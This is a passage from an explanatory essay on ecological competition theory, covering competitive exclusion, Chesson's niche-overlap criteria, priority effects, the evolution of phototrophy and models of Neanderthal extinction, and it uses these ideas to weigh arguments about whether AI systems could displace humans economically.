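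If both coefficients rise to 0.9 and nothing else changes, population 1 can still enter, since 1,000 is more than 720. But population 2 can't, since 800 is less than 900, so it dies out and population 1 grows to 1,000. Population 1 has the same advantage as before. The outcome changes from coexistence to exclusion because the overlap is greater, and this happens once the coefficients pass 0.8.

Even when two populations coexist, one can greatly reduce the other. In the first case, population 2 survives at 312.5, 61 percent below the 800 it would reach alone, while population 1 loses only 19 percent.

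### Separating advantage from overlap

The example was simple because the two coefficients were equal. The ecologist Peter Chesson found a way to separate overlap from advantage when they are not. He measures niche overlap with a number, ρ (the Greek letter rho):

ρ = √(a₁₂a₂₁)

Niche overlap is 0 when at least one of the populations has no effect on the other, and 1 when, on average, they limit each other as much as they limit themselves. Gause estimated that a given volume of *P. caudatum* ate 1.64 times as much as the same volume of *P. aurelia*, so *P. aurelia* ate 0.61 times as much as *P. caudatum*. Their overlap is the square root of 1.64 × 0.61, which is 1, as expected for two species that eat the same food and nothing else.

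Chesson measures advantage with a fitness ratio, which in these symbols is:

(K₁ / K₂) × √(a₂₁ / a₁₂)

Two populations can coexist only if this ratio lies between ρ and 1/ρ. The condition is the invasion test in another form. The test requires K₁/K₂ to be greater than a₁₂ and less than 1/a₂₁, and multiplying all three quantities by √(a₂₁/a₁₂) gives Chesson's version. It produces the same answers for the example:

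| | Both coefficients 0.6 | Both coefficients 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness ratio | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Niche overlap, ρ | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Ratios that allow coexistence | 0.6 to 1.67 | 0.9 to 1.11 |
| Final sizes | 812.5 and 312.5 | 1,000 and 0 |

Hardin's principle is the extreme case. As ρ approaches 1, the range of fitness ratios that allows coexistence shrinks to exactly 1, and any advantage lets one population exclude the other. With less overlap, the weaker population can survive a bigger disadvantage. Its competitor can be almost twice as fit if ρ is 0.5, and almost ten times as fit if ρ is 0.1. But a large enough advantage excludes the weaker population at any overlap above zero.

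"Fitness" in this formula includes how strongly each population affects the other as well as ability, so one-sided dependence can be as dangerous as a difference in skill. Suppose the carrying capacities stay the same, but population 2 hardly affects population 1 (a₁₂ = 0.1) while population 1 strongly affects population 2 (a₂₁ = 0.9). The overlap is 0.3, which allows coexistence at fitness ratios up to 3.33, but the fitness ratio is 3.75, so population 2 dies out.

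### Who wins on a single resource

The coefficients in the Lotka-Volterra equations show that one population holds another back, but not how, because the equations don't include food. David Tilman, an ecologist who studies competition between plants and between algae, supplied a rule for the simplest case, in which two populations need the same resource. Each population has a level of the resource, called R* ("R-star"), at which births only just replace deaths. The population with the lower R* wins, because it keeps growing and using up the resource after the level has fallen too low for its rival.

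Wang and Liu (2019), in *Overcome Competitive Exclusion in Ecosystems*, give a numerical example. Two consumers reproduce at the same rate, equal to the amount of food available, but one dies at a rate of 0.0006 and the other at 0.0005. These death rates are also their R* values. The longer-lived consumer's population grows until it has driven the food down to 0.0005, where the other consumer's births no longer cover its deaths and it dies out. Both populations could hold steady only if their R* values were exactly equal. Extended to more resources, this classical argument implies that the number of consumer species coexisting at steady numbers cannot exceed the number of resources.

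An experiment with Gause's third species supports the rule. *P. bursaria* carries green algae inside its cell, which make sugars from light and can feed their host. *Ingredients for protist coexistence* reports that *P. bursaria* with its algae coexisted with either of two other bacteria-eating species, but that one species excluded the other when researchers removed the algae. These outcomes matched predictions based on each species' R* when it lived alone. The experiment also casts some doubt on the divided-tube explanation, since *P. bursaria* may have survived in Gause's experiments partly because of its algae. Gause himself suspected that chemicals released by one species might have affected the other.

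Under Tilman's rule, being bigger, faster or cleverer helps a population win only if it lets that population live on less of the resource. Where people buy and sell the resource, scarcity raises its price, so the equivalent of a low R* is being able to break even at a price that drives every competitor out of business.

### Five assumptions, and where they fail

Hardin's conclusion follows only if several things are true at once, and each of them is false somewhere in nature or in the laboratory.

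- **There is only one limiting resource.** *P. bursaria* with its algae has two sources of food, and it coexists with competitors that it cannot live with when bacteria are the only food.
- **Conditions stay constant.** Plankton, discussed below, are the classic exception. Arctic plants are another. Savile (1960), in *Limitations of the Competitive Exclusion Principle*, reports that the severe environment there often overrides competition, and that related species with extremely similar needs often grow together, presumably because few plants survive long enough to crowd their neighbours.
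- **The competitors mix freely.** Lions listen for the calls of African wild dogs and steal their kills. The dogs avoid them by making their dens where lions are less likely to hear them, as Macmillan's textbook describes.
- **There is enough time.** In a computer simulation by Stevenson, a fast-breeding species took an average of 654 generations to eliminate a slow-breeding one. For trees that take 30 years to mature, that would be nearly 20,000 years, and anyone who looked at the forest in the meantime would see two species living together.
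- **Traits stay fixed.** On some Galápagos islands the small ground finch drinks cactus nectar. On others a carpenter bee competes for the nectar, and there the finches eat more seeds and insects. The nectar-drinking birds also have shorter wings, which probably help them get around the flowers.

### The paradox of the plankton

The most famous challenge to the principle came from G. Evelyn Hutchinson in 1961. He pointed out that phytoplankton, the microscopic algae that drift in lakes and seas, all need light, carbon dioxide and much the same minerals, and that the water they live in offers few separate places to specialise in. In summer, nutrients are so scarce that competition should be fierce. A few species should therefore have eliminated the rest, but a single stretch of water contains a great many.

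Hutchinson proposed that the competition never finishes. The outcome depends on how long one species needs to eliminate another in constant conditions, compared with how long conditions take to change. If elimination is much faster, the losing species is gone before a change can help it. If the two take a similar time, the advantage may pass to another species before the first has won.

Changing conditions cannot fully explain coexistence, because they only delay exclusion unless something also favors whichever species has become rare. In Hardin's bank, if the two depositors take exactly equal turns at the better interest rate, neither ever wins. But if one depositor has the better rate in 51 years out of every 100, that depositor still ends up with everything, only much later.

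One such advantage arises when species do well at different times and can survive bad times in a protected form. The seeds of desert flowers, for example, can wait in the soil for a good year, and different species germinate in different years. When a species is rare, its seedlings have plenty of room in a good year, whereas the seedlings of a common species crowd each other. Each species therefore limits itself more than it limits the others, so in Chesson's terms ρ is below 1 even though they all need the same water and soil.

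In Stevenson's simulation, alternating seasons sometimes let two competing species coexist. His simulated foragers wander over a grid of 2,500 cells, eat whatever has grown there and store the surplus. The two species differ only in how readily they reproduce. In a permanent summer, ten fast breeders introduced among a hundred slow breeders eliminated them in every run. Stevenson then alternated summers with winters when food was scarce. The slow breeders went into winter with larger stores, and the fast breeders recovered sooner in spring from very low numbers. In some of these runs, both species survived for more than a million generations. But this happened only within narrow ranges of season length and breeding rate, and outside them one species usually still excluded the other.

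Ecologists have proposed many other solutions. Wang and Liu list patchy environments, species that feed on each other's waste, toxins, and contests like rock-paper-scissors, in which every species beats one rival and loses to another. They think none of these works in general without special assumptions, and they offer their own solution, in which two hunters sometimes chase the same prey. As a species becomes more common, its members more often chase the same prey, so it slows its own growth. In one of their simulations, two consumers lived steadily on a single resource although one's death rate was 8 percent higher.

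None of the many explanations has won general acceptance. Wang and Liu write that ecologists rarely observe competitive exclusion in natural ecosystems and do not fully understand why. One gram of rainforest soil can contain between 2,000 and 18,000 distinct microbial genomes. Exclusion is easy to produce in a well-stirred tube with one kind of food, but most environments are less uniform.

### What the second premise needs

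Predicting that one agent will exclude another requires estimating both how much better it is and how much the two overlap. The claim that AI systems will be better at reasoning concerns only the first. Without an estimate of the overlap, nobody can tell whether the situation resembles the example with coefficients of 0.6 or the one with 0.9.

Competitors overlap in their use of particular resources, so a claim that one will exclude another has to specify the resource. Two AI companies that need the same chips and sell the same service to the same customers may have an overlap close to 1, and a small lasting advantage could then be enough for one to exclude the other. They can also reduce the overlap deliberately. Hardin observed that businesses escape competition by selling slightly different products and protecting the differences with patents and copyrights. The overlap between people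 and AI systems varies by resource, so a general comparison of their abilities cannot establish whether one would exclude the other.

The overlap does not have to be high if the advantage is very large. At an overlap of 0.3, a competitor has to be more than 3.3 times as fit to exclude its rival. That gap would be extraordinary between two species of *Paramecium*, but it might not be between a person and a machine that can do a day's work in minutes. Defenders of the premise can therefore argue either that the overlap is high or that the advantage is enormous, but either way they have to say which scarce resource they mean.

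## Why being first can keep others out

The remaining possible result of the invasion test is that neither population can increase from small numbers while the other is established. Whichever arrived first then stays, even if the other is the better competitor. The argument's third premise depends on this result, because under that premise an AI system can win either by being better or by arriving first. People often confuse the two, but experiments can separate them.

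*The exotic species Senecio inaequidens pays the price for arriving late* describes an experiment with *Senecio*, a ragwort that has invaded parts of Europe. The researchers grew it in pots with native grassland plants and varied the sowing order. *Senecio* made up 96 percent of the plant matter above ground when it was sown first, 40 percent when everything was sown together, and less than 0.6 percent when the natives had a three-week start. The natives also grew poorly when they were sown second.

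Competitive ability also affects whether an early arrival keeps others out. In *Consequences of phenological shifts are determined by the number of generations*, two species of flour beetle generally ended up with larger populations the earlier they arrived. *Tribolium confusum* reached higher numbers than *T. castaneum* when each lived alone. But *T. castaneum* appeared to be the stronger competitor, because with an early start it could eliminate *T. confusum*. So doing well alone, doing well against a rival and arriving early are separate advantages.

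### Using up the resource or changing the place

Ecologists use the term "priority effect" for an outcome that depends on the order of arrival. Stroud, Delory and colleagues (2024), in *Priority effects transcend scales and disciplines in biology*, distinguish two ways a first arrival can hold back a later one. In niche preemption, the first arrival uses up something the newcomer needs. In niche modification, it changes the conditions so that the place no longer suits the newcomer, even if food is plentiful.

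Both seem to happen in the nectar of the sticky monkeyflower, a Californian shrub. The nectar contains no microbes until hummingbirds bring in bacteria and yeasts. Chappell, Dhami and colleagues (2022), in *Wide-ranging consequences of priority effects governed by an overarching factor*, sampled 1,152 flowers at 12 sites and found that either bacteria or yeasts usually dominated a flower. The two shared dominance less often than chance would predict.

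To test whether arrival order could be the cause, researchers filled small tubes with artificial nectar and added the most common bacterium and the most common yeast in different orders. After five days, about the life of a flower, each species had strongly suppressed the other if it arrived first. The bacteria do this by modification, making the nectar acidic. Acidic nectar without bacteria also slowed the yeast, but only when the researchers added the yeast in small numbers. The yeast probably works by preemption, using up amino acids before the bacteria can use them.

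A more drastic kind of modification destroys the conditions in which a competitor could arise. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) calls this "pulling up the ladder", a phrase borrowed from the astrobiologists Schulze-Makuch and Bains. Life began in an atmosphere without oxygen, and some of its descendants then filled the air with it. Living things could adapt to the oxygen, but it ruled out the chemistry that had produced life. Charles Darwin had suggested a simpler reason why life does not keep starting afresh. He wrote in a letter that any new living matter "would be instantly devoured or absorbed" by existing organisms.

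Darwin's explanation is preemption, which ends when the incumbent disappears. Stroud and colleagues give the example of birds and placental mammals, which diversified rapidly after most of the dinosaurs died out. A change to the environment, however, can outlast whatever made it. If all life disappeared tomorrow, nothing would be left to eat a newly formed organism, but the oxygen that earlier life produced would still be there.

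### When neither can enter

The Lotka-Volterra equations show how a worse competitor can avoid being displaced. If the carrying capacities stay at K₁ = 1,000 and K₂ = 800 but both competition coefficients rise to 1.5, each member of one population holds back the other population more than it holds back its own.

Population 1 can enter against an established population 2 only if K₁ is greater than 1.5 × 800 = 1,200, but K₁ is only 1,000. Population 2 can enter against an established population 1 only if K₂ is greater than 1.5 × 1,000 = 1,500, but K₂ is only 800. Neither population can enter once the other is established, so whichever is established first keeps the other out.

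Population 1 is still the better competitor. Suppose that the two breed at the same rate, r, when they are rare. Subtracting population 2's growth rate per head from population 1's leaves:

r × (0.000875N₁ − 0.00025N₂)

Population 1 gains on population 2 whenever it has more than two-sevenths as many members. If each starts with ten members, population 1 takes over. If population 2 has already reached 800, ten newcomers from population 1 die out, but 229 arriving together would succeed, because two-sevenths of 800 is about 228.6.

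To establish itself against an existing population of 1,000, Population 2 would need more than 3,500 members at once, over four times as many as its environment can support. Being first therefore protects a strong incumbent far better than a weak one.

The weak incumbent's protection also has a limit. If population 2 is established at 800, a newcomer needs a carrying capacity above 1,200 to enter. It can then grow from even a handful of members, and population 2 dies out. In Chesson's terms, the overlap ρ is 1.5, so arrival order decides the outcome only when the two populations are of similar strength, with a fitness ratio between 0.67 and 1.5.

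Competition for a single food is not enough to make each population harm the other more than itself. By Tilman's rule, the population that can live on less of the food wins, whoever came first, so an incumbent that uses up the food can only delay a better competitor. A delay may be enough if the habitat is short-lived, as with a flower that lasts five days. Otherwise the incumbent has to do something extra, such as make acid that it tolerates better than its rivals do.

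Rivals can also adapt. Chappell and colleagues moved yeast into fresh nectar three times a week for 60 days, about one flowering season. Yeast kept in acidic nectar, or in nectar that bacteria had already changed, later suffered less from bacteria that arrived first. This adaptation may have made the yeast grow slightly worse in normal nectar, but the evidence for that was borderline.

An AI company that had already bought chips and signed up customers might similarly hold off a slightly better rival, at least for a time. To hold off a much better one, it would need something more, such as deliberate suppression. Nobody has measured how much better a rival company would have to be to overcome that head start, and the factor of 1.5 comes only from the numbers chosen for the example.

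### Why only two ways of living on light

As far as anyone knows, organisms have evolved a way to get energy from light only twice. It is odd that something easy enough to happen twice has not happened again in billions of years. Burnetti, Stroud and Ratcliff (2026), in *Priority effects inhibit the repeated evolution of phototrophy*, argue that the two existing systems keep a third from evolving.

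One system for capturing light uses retinal, a pigment that many microbes hold inside a small protein called a rhodopsin. Each photon of light the pigment absorbs pushes one proton across the cell's membrane, which stores a little energy. The other system, found in plants, uses chlorophyll and related pigments. Its core is more than five times as heavy as a rhodopsin and contains at least eight pigment and helper molecules, and it also has antennae of extra pigment to gather light. But it typically pumps two to four protons per photon, and it can use light to build living matter from carbon dioxide, which rhodopsins cannot do.

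A cell can therefore get the most energy from each photon or from each unit of protein, but no single design does both. Burnetti and colleagues modelled the chlorophyll and retinal systems at 1,000 light levels, from near darkness to full sunlight at the equator. At each level they gave each system the antenna size that produced the most energy per unit of protein, and they accounted for light damage to the machinery. The systems performed equally well at about 186 micromoles of photons per square metre per second, roughly a twentieth of the brightest light in the model. Chlorophyll was better on both measures in dimmer light, and retinal was in brighter light. The crossover point is close to the light level above which retinal is unusually common in the ocean.

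A newly evolved third system would start out crude, so at any light level it would lose to one of two systems that had been improving for billions of years, even if it could eventually have surpassed both. The incumbents would be better competitors when the newcomer appeared because they had started earlier, whereas in the example with coefficients of 1.5, the incumbent can hold on even if it is the worse competitor.

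Burnetti and colleagues think chlorophyll was able to evolve despite an established competitor because even a very poor early version could have used light to turn carbon dioxide into living matter, which retinal could not do. It could have survived that way until it became good at producing energy. This explanation implies that retinal came first. Fossils cannot confirm that order, but the colours the two pigments absorb are consistent with it. Retinal absorbs the middle of the visible spectrum, which is the light most available under water, and chlorophyll absorbs the light on either side, as one would expect if retinal was already using the middle. Burnetti and colleagues predict that any planet with life will have at most two well-developed systems for capturing light, and only one if the first can both produce energy and fix carbon.

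This account combines a model of how modern molecules perform with an inference about the distant past. No one has seen a third system arise and fail, and one that died out early might have left no trace. But the account does show how a niche can be too broad for one occupant and still closed to a third. Rhodopsin and chlorophyll systems both survive because each has a limit built into its structure. A rhodopsin cannot pump more protons per photon without parts that would make it a different kind of machine, and biologists know of no chlorophyll core close to a rhodopsin in size.

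The same argument would apply to people and AI systems only if machines did some kind of work worse than people for reasons that engineers cannot remove. A trade-off between two designs also does not guarantee that they will have different owners. Some bacteria and marine diatoms carry both light systems and switch between them as the light or the supply of iron changes. Similarly, one company could run a large, expensive model for hard problems and a small, cheap one for easy problems.

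### Why there is only one technological species

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued that beings like humans are so improbable that most habitable planets never produce them. On his view, evolution had to pass through one or more "hard steps", each of which would normally take longer than the planet stays habitable. The usual candidates are traits that seem to have evolved only once. Mills and colleagues reply that a trait can appear only once for any of three reasons:

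- It really is improbable.
- It is fairly easy to evolve, but the first lineage to do so suppressed the others, either by occupying the niche or by changing the environment.
- It evolved several times, and the other lineages died out without leaving a record that anyone can recognise.

They illustrate the third with an amoeba called *Paulinella*. Its ancestors took in photosynthetic bacteria 90 to 140 million years ago and turned them into something like the chloroplasts in plant cells. The ancestors of plants and algae had done the same more than a billion years ago, and biologists long thought it had happened only once. Biologists know of just three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella*, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If those three had lived and died out in the distant past, nobody would know about the second case.

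Mills and colleagues suggest that human-like intelligence may also have evolved more than once, among hominins or among primates generally, and that humans might then have "pulled up the ladder" by dominating the niche and driving the others extinct. They offer this only as a possibility, and the evidence for it is weak. Their one specific case is the Neanderthals, and researchers still dispute whether modern humans caused the Neanderthals' extinction. The two groups were also close relatives, so they may have inherited much of their intelligence from a shared ancestor instead of evolving it separately. Finally, Neanderthals were in Europe first, so if modern humans did displace them, a later arrival displaced an earlier one, which is the opposite of a priority effect.

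A further difficulty is that a priority effect can explain why no second technological species arose after humans, but not why the first took so long. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, sees no fundamental reason why a technological species could not have appeared at any time in the past 500 million years, so he counts human origins as an unlikely step. Mills and colleagues answer that the air has reliably held enough oxygen for humans for only about 400 million years. That still leaves hundreds of millions of years in which animals could breathe the air and there was no incumbent. Mills and colleagues also point out that an earlier industrial civilisation might have left no trace that geologists could recognise. That makes the idea very hard to test. The physicist Paul Davies, in Nautilus' *We Might Not Be So Strange* (2025), calls the wider dispute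 over hard steps "far from proven either way".

Bostrom makes the related claim in *Superintelligence* that humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". In his view, they filled that niche because they got there first, not because they were the best suited to it. His claim doesn't depend on humans having shut anyone out.

This makes sense if intelligence evolves slowly and civilisation follows quickly. The first species to cross the threshold will be only just over it, and will build cities before natural selection can make it much smarter. The human record fits this fairly well, since farming, writing and industry all came within about 12,000 years. "Stupidest possible" is too strong, because nobody knows how little intelligence would have been enough. If the threshold had more to do with learning from others than with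 individual intelligence, as Boyd and colleagues believe, a species with cleverer individuals might even have failed to cross it. But it is hard to dispute the weaker claim that humans could have taken this niche without being anywhere near its best possible occupant.

If that is right, humans are in the position of population 2 in the example. They may be safe from a slightly more capable rival but still lose to a much more capable one.

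### Why human incumbency does not keep AI out

People already control almost everything AI would need, including land, power stations, chip factories, money and the law. In a pot of grassland plants, a similar head start was enough to keep *Senecio* below 1 percent. People's head start does not keep AI out, mainly because they are building AI and supplying it with what it needs.

Being very unlike people may not be enough to get AI systems into the cognitive niche, because a newcomer that differs in kind from those already there does not always escape a priority effect. *Priority effects drive strain-level community composition of honeybee gut microbiota* tested whether the bacteria already living in a bee's gut keep out mainly newcomers of their own species, which presumably need the same things. The researchers left one species out of the first group of arrivals and then introduced a strain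 of that species with the latecomers. Competition within the species explained only part of the priority effect.

Some first arrivals help later ones, which Stroud and colleagues call a facilitative priority effect. Desert shrubs, for example, cast shade in which more delicate plants can grow. In the guts of infants, the first microbes break down large molecules into smaller ones that others can eat. A newcomer benefits overall when this help outweighs the loss of the resources the first arrival has used up. Similarly, AI systems would not exist without people, who built electrical grids and chip factories for their own purposes and wrote the text from which language models learn.

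The incumbents' help also removes two of newcomers' usual disadvantages. Newcomers are usually rare, and in the example ten may fail where 229 would succeed, but a company can start thousands of copies of an AI system at once. Newcomers are also usually crude, which is why a third way of using light would lose before it could improve, but developers can keep an inferior AI system going for years on investors' money and release it when it is good enough to compete. Computers also gained an early foothold in work that people did slowly, such as long calculations, much as chlorophyll may have started with carbon dioxide.

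Humans, the incumbents, help AI systems enter the niche because they do not act as a group. A company that builds a profitable system gains from it even if people elsewhere lose their work, and a company that refuses to build one may only leave the profit to a competitor. In this respect, human incumbency is weaker than that of the native plants, which compete with one another but do not help the ragwort grow.

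Unlike plants, people can see the newcomer coming and decide what to give it. The Oxford Martin School (2014), announcing Bostrom's book, reports his point that "we get to make the first move". Governments can refuse permission for a data centre, and companies can decline to train a system they do not trust. Such refusals work only if enough incumbents go along with them, and only while AI systems depend on people for chips and power.

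## Whether modern humans displaced the Neanderthals

The arrival of modern humans in Neanderthal Europe is the closest known case of two populations in the same place both relying on knowledge to survive. The Neanderthals later died out, and researchers still disagree about whether modern humans were the cause.

### When and where they met

Neanderthals had lived in Europe and western Asia for hundreds of thousands of years when modern humans began to settle in Europe, about 45,000 years ago. The Neanderthals disappeared about 40,000 years ago, so the two shared the continent for roughly 5,000 years.

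In any one region the overlap was often shorter. In southern Italy, according to *The Human Remains From the MIS 6 Site of Grotta Del Poggio* (2025), modern humans arrived 44,000 to 43,000 years ago and the last known Neanderthals date from about 43,000 years ago, so the two had little or no contact. *Pathways at the Iberian crossroads* (2025) puts the overlap in northern Iberia at about 43,000 to 41,000 years ago, though no site there has alternating layers from the two groups. Mandrin Cave in the Rhône Valley does have such layers, because Neanderthals lived there before and after modern humans. Some Neanderthals may have survived in southern Iberia until about 36,000 years ago, according to *Regional impacts of climate change and its relevance to human evolution* (2020).

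Modern humans and Neanderthals met long before modern humans spread into Europe. *Reconstructing contact and a potential interbreeding geographical zone* (2024) lists three periods of interbreeding, at about 250,000 to 200,000, 120,000 to 100,000 and 60,000 to 50,000 years ago. Modern humans were in the Levant by 120,000 years ago. In *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration* (2017), Kolodny and Feldman think the two species' ranges may have overlapped there for tens of thousands of years before the spread into Europe. Such a long delay would be surprising if modern humans displaced the Neanderthals because they were innately more intelligent.

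People outside Africa carry Neanderthal DNA today because their ancestors interbred with Neanderthals. According to *Earliest modern human genomes constrain timing of Neanderthal admixture* (2024), an early modern human who lived in Romania about 40,000 years ago, and four who lived in Bulgaria about 44,000 years ago, probably had Neanderthal ancestors within the previous 10 to 20 generations.

### The case for competition

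Competitive exclusion was possible only if the two groups needed the same things. Banks, d'Errico and colleagues (2008), in *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion*, tested this by treating each group's way of life as if it were a species. They used the locations of dated archaeological sites and simulations of the ancient climate to estimate the temperatures, rainfall and terrain each group lived in. They did this for three periods: a series of mild spells from 43,300 to 40,200 years ago, a severe cold phase that ended 38,600 years ago, and a mild phase that ended 36,500 years ago.

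The two niches overlapped broadly in the mild spells and the cold phase. By the final phase, modern humans occupied most of central and southern Europe, while the Neanderthals' range had shrunk to the Mediterranean. To find out whether the climate was responsible, Banks and colleagues took the conditions in which Neanderthals had lived during the cold phase and looked for them in the final phase, which was mild. The suitable area had grown, but the Neanderthals were using only a small part of it. Banks and colleagues concluded that modern humans had kept them out of the rest.

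This conclusion rests on only nine Neanderthal sites from the cold phase and five from the final one. The projection put three or four of those five in suitable territory, depending on how strictly one reads it, and neither result was statistically significant by the paper's own figures. The dates are also a problem, because if most Neanderthals had disappeared by 40,000 years ago, the final-phase sites reflect only a few survivors, and modern humans may have moved into land that was already empty.

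Later work supports the idea that food was the limiting resource. Both species hunted large herbivores, and Vidal-Cordasco and colleagues (2023) found in *Neanderthal coexistence with Homo sapiens in Europe* that the number of these animals the land could support affected whether the two species coexisted. Competition for prey would explain this, but a shortage of prey would also have hurt Neanderthals who had no competitors.

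In *Quantifying the potential causes of Neanderthal extinction* (2020), the climate physicist Axel Timmermann compared the possible causes by simulating both populations as they moved and met in a rapidly changing climate. He could reproduce a realistic extinction only by making *Homo sapiens* considerably better at exploiting scarce food. Abrupt climate shifts mattered in some regions, especially northern Europe, but did not cause the extinction as a whole. Interbreeding did not cause it either, according to Popular Archaeology's *Supercomputer model simulations reveal cause of Neanderthal extinction*. In a statement from the IBS Center for Climate Physics, which he directs, Timmermann called the Neanderthals' extinction "the first major extinction caused by our own species".

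That is too confident, because Timmermann chose the size of the advantage himself. His simulation shows that a large advantage would have been enough and that nothing else he tried was, but it is not evidence that modern humans had one. A newer simulation supports his finding about the climate but gives more weight to population size. Anthropology.net's *What 15,520 simulations say about Neanderthal extinction* (2026) reports that climate rarely wiped out the Neanderthals unless the incoming population of modern humans grew large.

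### How a richer culture could win

An advantage in getting food can come from culture rather than a better brain. In 2016 William Gilpin, Marcus Feldman and Kenichi Aoki published a model in which modern humans and Neanderthals can have equal abilities and differ only in culture. In *Ecocultural range-expansion scenarios for the replacement or assimilation of Neanderthals* (2018), Wakano, Gilpin and colleagues explain how the model works and extend it to populations that spread across a landscape.

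The model starts from the Lotka-Volterra equations, in which each population has a fixed carrying capacity, K. Gilpin and his co-authors let K depend on the population's culture level, z, which could stand for the number of different tools it has or how sophisticated they are:

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁ × (1 − (N₁ + a₁₂N₂) / K₁(z₁))

The equation for population 2 has the same form. Culture level in turn depends on population size, because a larger population is more likely to innovate. Population growth therefore tends to raise the culture level, which allows the population to grow further.

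This feedback can leave an isolated population in either of two stable states. Suppose that a region can feed 400 people who have a simple culture or 1,000 who have a rich one, and that it takes 600 people to sustain the rich culture. A population of 400 stays at 400 because it is too small to sustain the rich culture, while a population of 1,000 is large enough to sustain it and stays at 1,000. Two groups with identical brains could be in different states because of something that happened to their ancestors.

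Suppose that 50 modern humans with the rich culture arrive among 400 Neanderthals with the simple one, and that both competition coefficients are 0.6. The newcomers can increase because their carrying capacity of 1,000 is more than 0.6 × 400 = 240. As they approach 1,000, the Neanderthals need a carrying capacity of more than 0.6 × 1,000 = 600 to survive. Theirs is only 400, so they die out, even though they outnumbered the newcomers eight to one at the start. If both coefficients were 0.3, the Neanderthals would survive, but their population would fall to about 110.

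The newcomers may fail, because 50 people are too few to keep a rich culture going for long. They keep it if their population passes 600 before it fades. Otherwise, both groups have a carrying capacity of 400 and, with competition coefficients of 0.6, settle at 250 each. This is why Gilpin and his co-authors found that a small group is more likely to exclude a large one when populations grow faster than cultures change. Exclusion is also more likely if a richer culture lets each person take more from the neighbouring group.

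Faster learning can produce the same result. Wakano and colleagues track the number of people who have a useful skill, such as making very small stone blades. Each child copies a random member of its own group. Skilled people lose the skill at a rate γ (gamma), and unskilled people invent it for themselves at a rate δ (delta), so in the long run the share of the population that has it is:

θ = δ / (γ + δ)

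Suppose a rich culture needs 300 skilled people. If θ is 0.5, that takes a population of 600. If θ is 0.8, it takes only 375, which is fewer than the 400 people a simple culture can support. A population of these better learners, living alone, would therefore always develop the rich culture, and would already have it when they met another population.

When Wakano and colleagues added geography to a model of competition between modern humans and Neanderthals, the modern humans often spread in two waves. The first wave was sparse, with few skilled members, and lived alongside the Neanderthals because the two groups competed only weakly. Where the two groups' cultures differed, a second wave could follow and replace the Neanderthals. The first wave would leave little for archaeologists to find, so the two groups may have overlapped for longer than the known sites suggest.

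The model shows how a cultural difference could have been decisive, but archaeologists disagree about whether there was one. Many think modern humans had better technology. Others see no substantial difference in technology or cognition, and think the Neanderthals were simply outnumbered.

### Replacement without any advantage

Feldman also worked with Kolodny on a model in which neither species has an advantage. It divides the world into Africa, where modern humans live, and Europe with the Levant, where Neanderthals live. At each step, a random band of hunter-gatherers dies out, and a copy of another band from the same region replaces it. A band's species doesn't affect its chances of dying out or being copied. Occasionally a band from Africa arrives in Europe and may take over a vacant territory.

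If Europe has room for 100 bands, a modern human band that gains a territory has only about one chance in 100 that its descendants will eventually occupy the whole continent. Most such bands eventually leave no descendants. But whenever modern humans disappear from Europe, more come from Africa, while no Neanderthal population elsewhere could recolonize Europe, so modern humans are certain to replace the Neanderthals if migration continues long enough.

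When Kolodny and Feldman also allowed Neanderthals to migrate to Africa in their model, modern humans were still very likely to displace the Neanderthals if they started with the larger population. A larger population sends out more migrants, and each migrant has better odds because it joins a smaller population.

Chance alone could have replaced the Neanderthals only if territories changed hands often enough while the two species overlapped. Kolodny and Feldman assumed an overlap of 12,000 years, counting the Levant as well as Europe. If Europe held 5,000 people in bands of 50, their model is consistent with the data as long as a typical territory changed hands at least once in about 500 years. An overlap of 5,000 years, which they also considered, would require a change about every 200 years, or a 12 percent chance per generation. That rate is within the range of 2 to 30 percent per generation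 at which traditional societies replace one another, but the comparison is loose because those societies are mostly farmers in groups of many hundreds or more.

Another objection is that the archaeological record seems to show modern humans steadily gaining ground, which does not look like chance. Kolodny and Feldman reply that we are looking at a process we know ended in replacement. Many of their simulation runs that ended in replacement also looked steady, especially towards the end.

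The model starts with more modern humans than Neanderthals but doesn't explain why there were more. If modern humans were more numerous because they had better tools or ate a wider range of food, they did have an advantage, and the model's starting numbers already reflect it. Wakano and colleagues say that nobody has a compelling explanation for the difference in numbers.

### Too few to survive

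Perhaps the Neanderthals would have died out even if modern humans had never arrived. Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity* with software that conservation biologists use for endangered species. They simulated populations of 50 to 5,000 Neanderthals for up to 10,000 years, without modern humans and with the birth and death rates of recent hunter-gatherers.

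Inbreeding alone threatened only the populations that started with 50 people. Allee effects, the difficulties that animals have when there are few of them, were much more dangerous. People in a sparse population may struggle to find a mate, for instance. A population that started with 1,000 people died out in all ten runs if such difficulties lengthened the average gap between a woman's births from three years to four. This is a small change, since gaps among recent hunter-gatherers range from 2.3 to 5.4 years. Random fluctuations in births, deaths and the sex ratio added to the risk.

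Small population size cannot by itself explain why Neanderthals died out within a few thousand years of modern humans' arrival, because genetic evidence suggests that their populations had been small for more than 300,000 years. Vaesen and colleagues suggest that modern humans may have harmed Neanderthals without competing with them for food, by settling between their groups and cutting them off from one another. RexMolón's *Extinción de los neandertales* describes a study that similarly suggests the spread of modern humans made it harder for Neanderthal groups to recover and stay in contact.

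New DNA evidence counts against a slow genetic decline among Neanderthals in northwestern Europe. *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe* (2026) compared early Neanderthals with some of the last ones and found no significant increase in harmful mutations. The study covered 27 Neanderthals who lived in Belgium and France between 49,000 and 40,000 years ago. Day (2026) reports in *The Neanderthal extinction mystery just got even stranger* that almost none of them had closely related parents. Benjamin Peter, one of the researchers, told Day that the population "does not seem to be dying out".

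*Skeletal Anomalies in The Neandertal Family of El Sidrón* (Ríos, Kivell and colleagues, 2019) interprets abnormal bones from a Spanish cave as evidence that inbreeding contributed to the Neanderthals' extinction. *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals* (2026) found that the last European Neanderthals were genetically very similar to one another, because most of them came from a single expansion that began in southwestern France about 65,000 years ago. The European population had shrunk to a small area and spread out again at least once, so a decline did not necessarily lead to extinction.

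### What the specialists think

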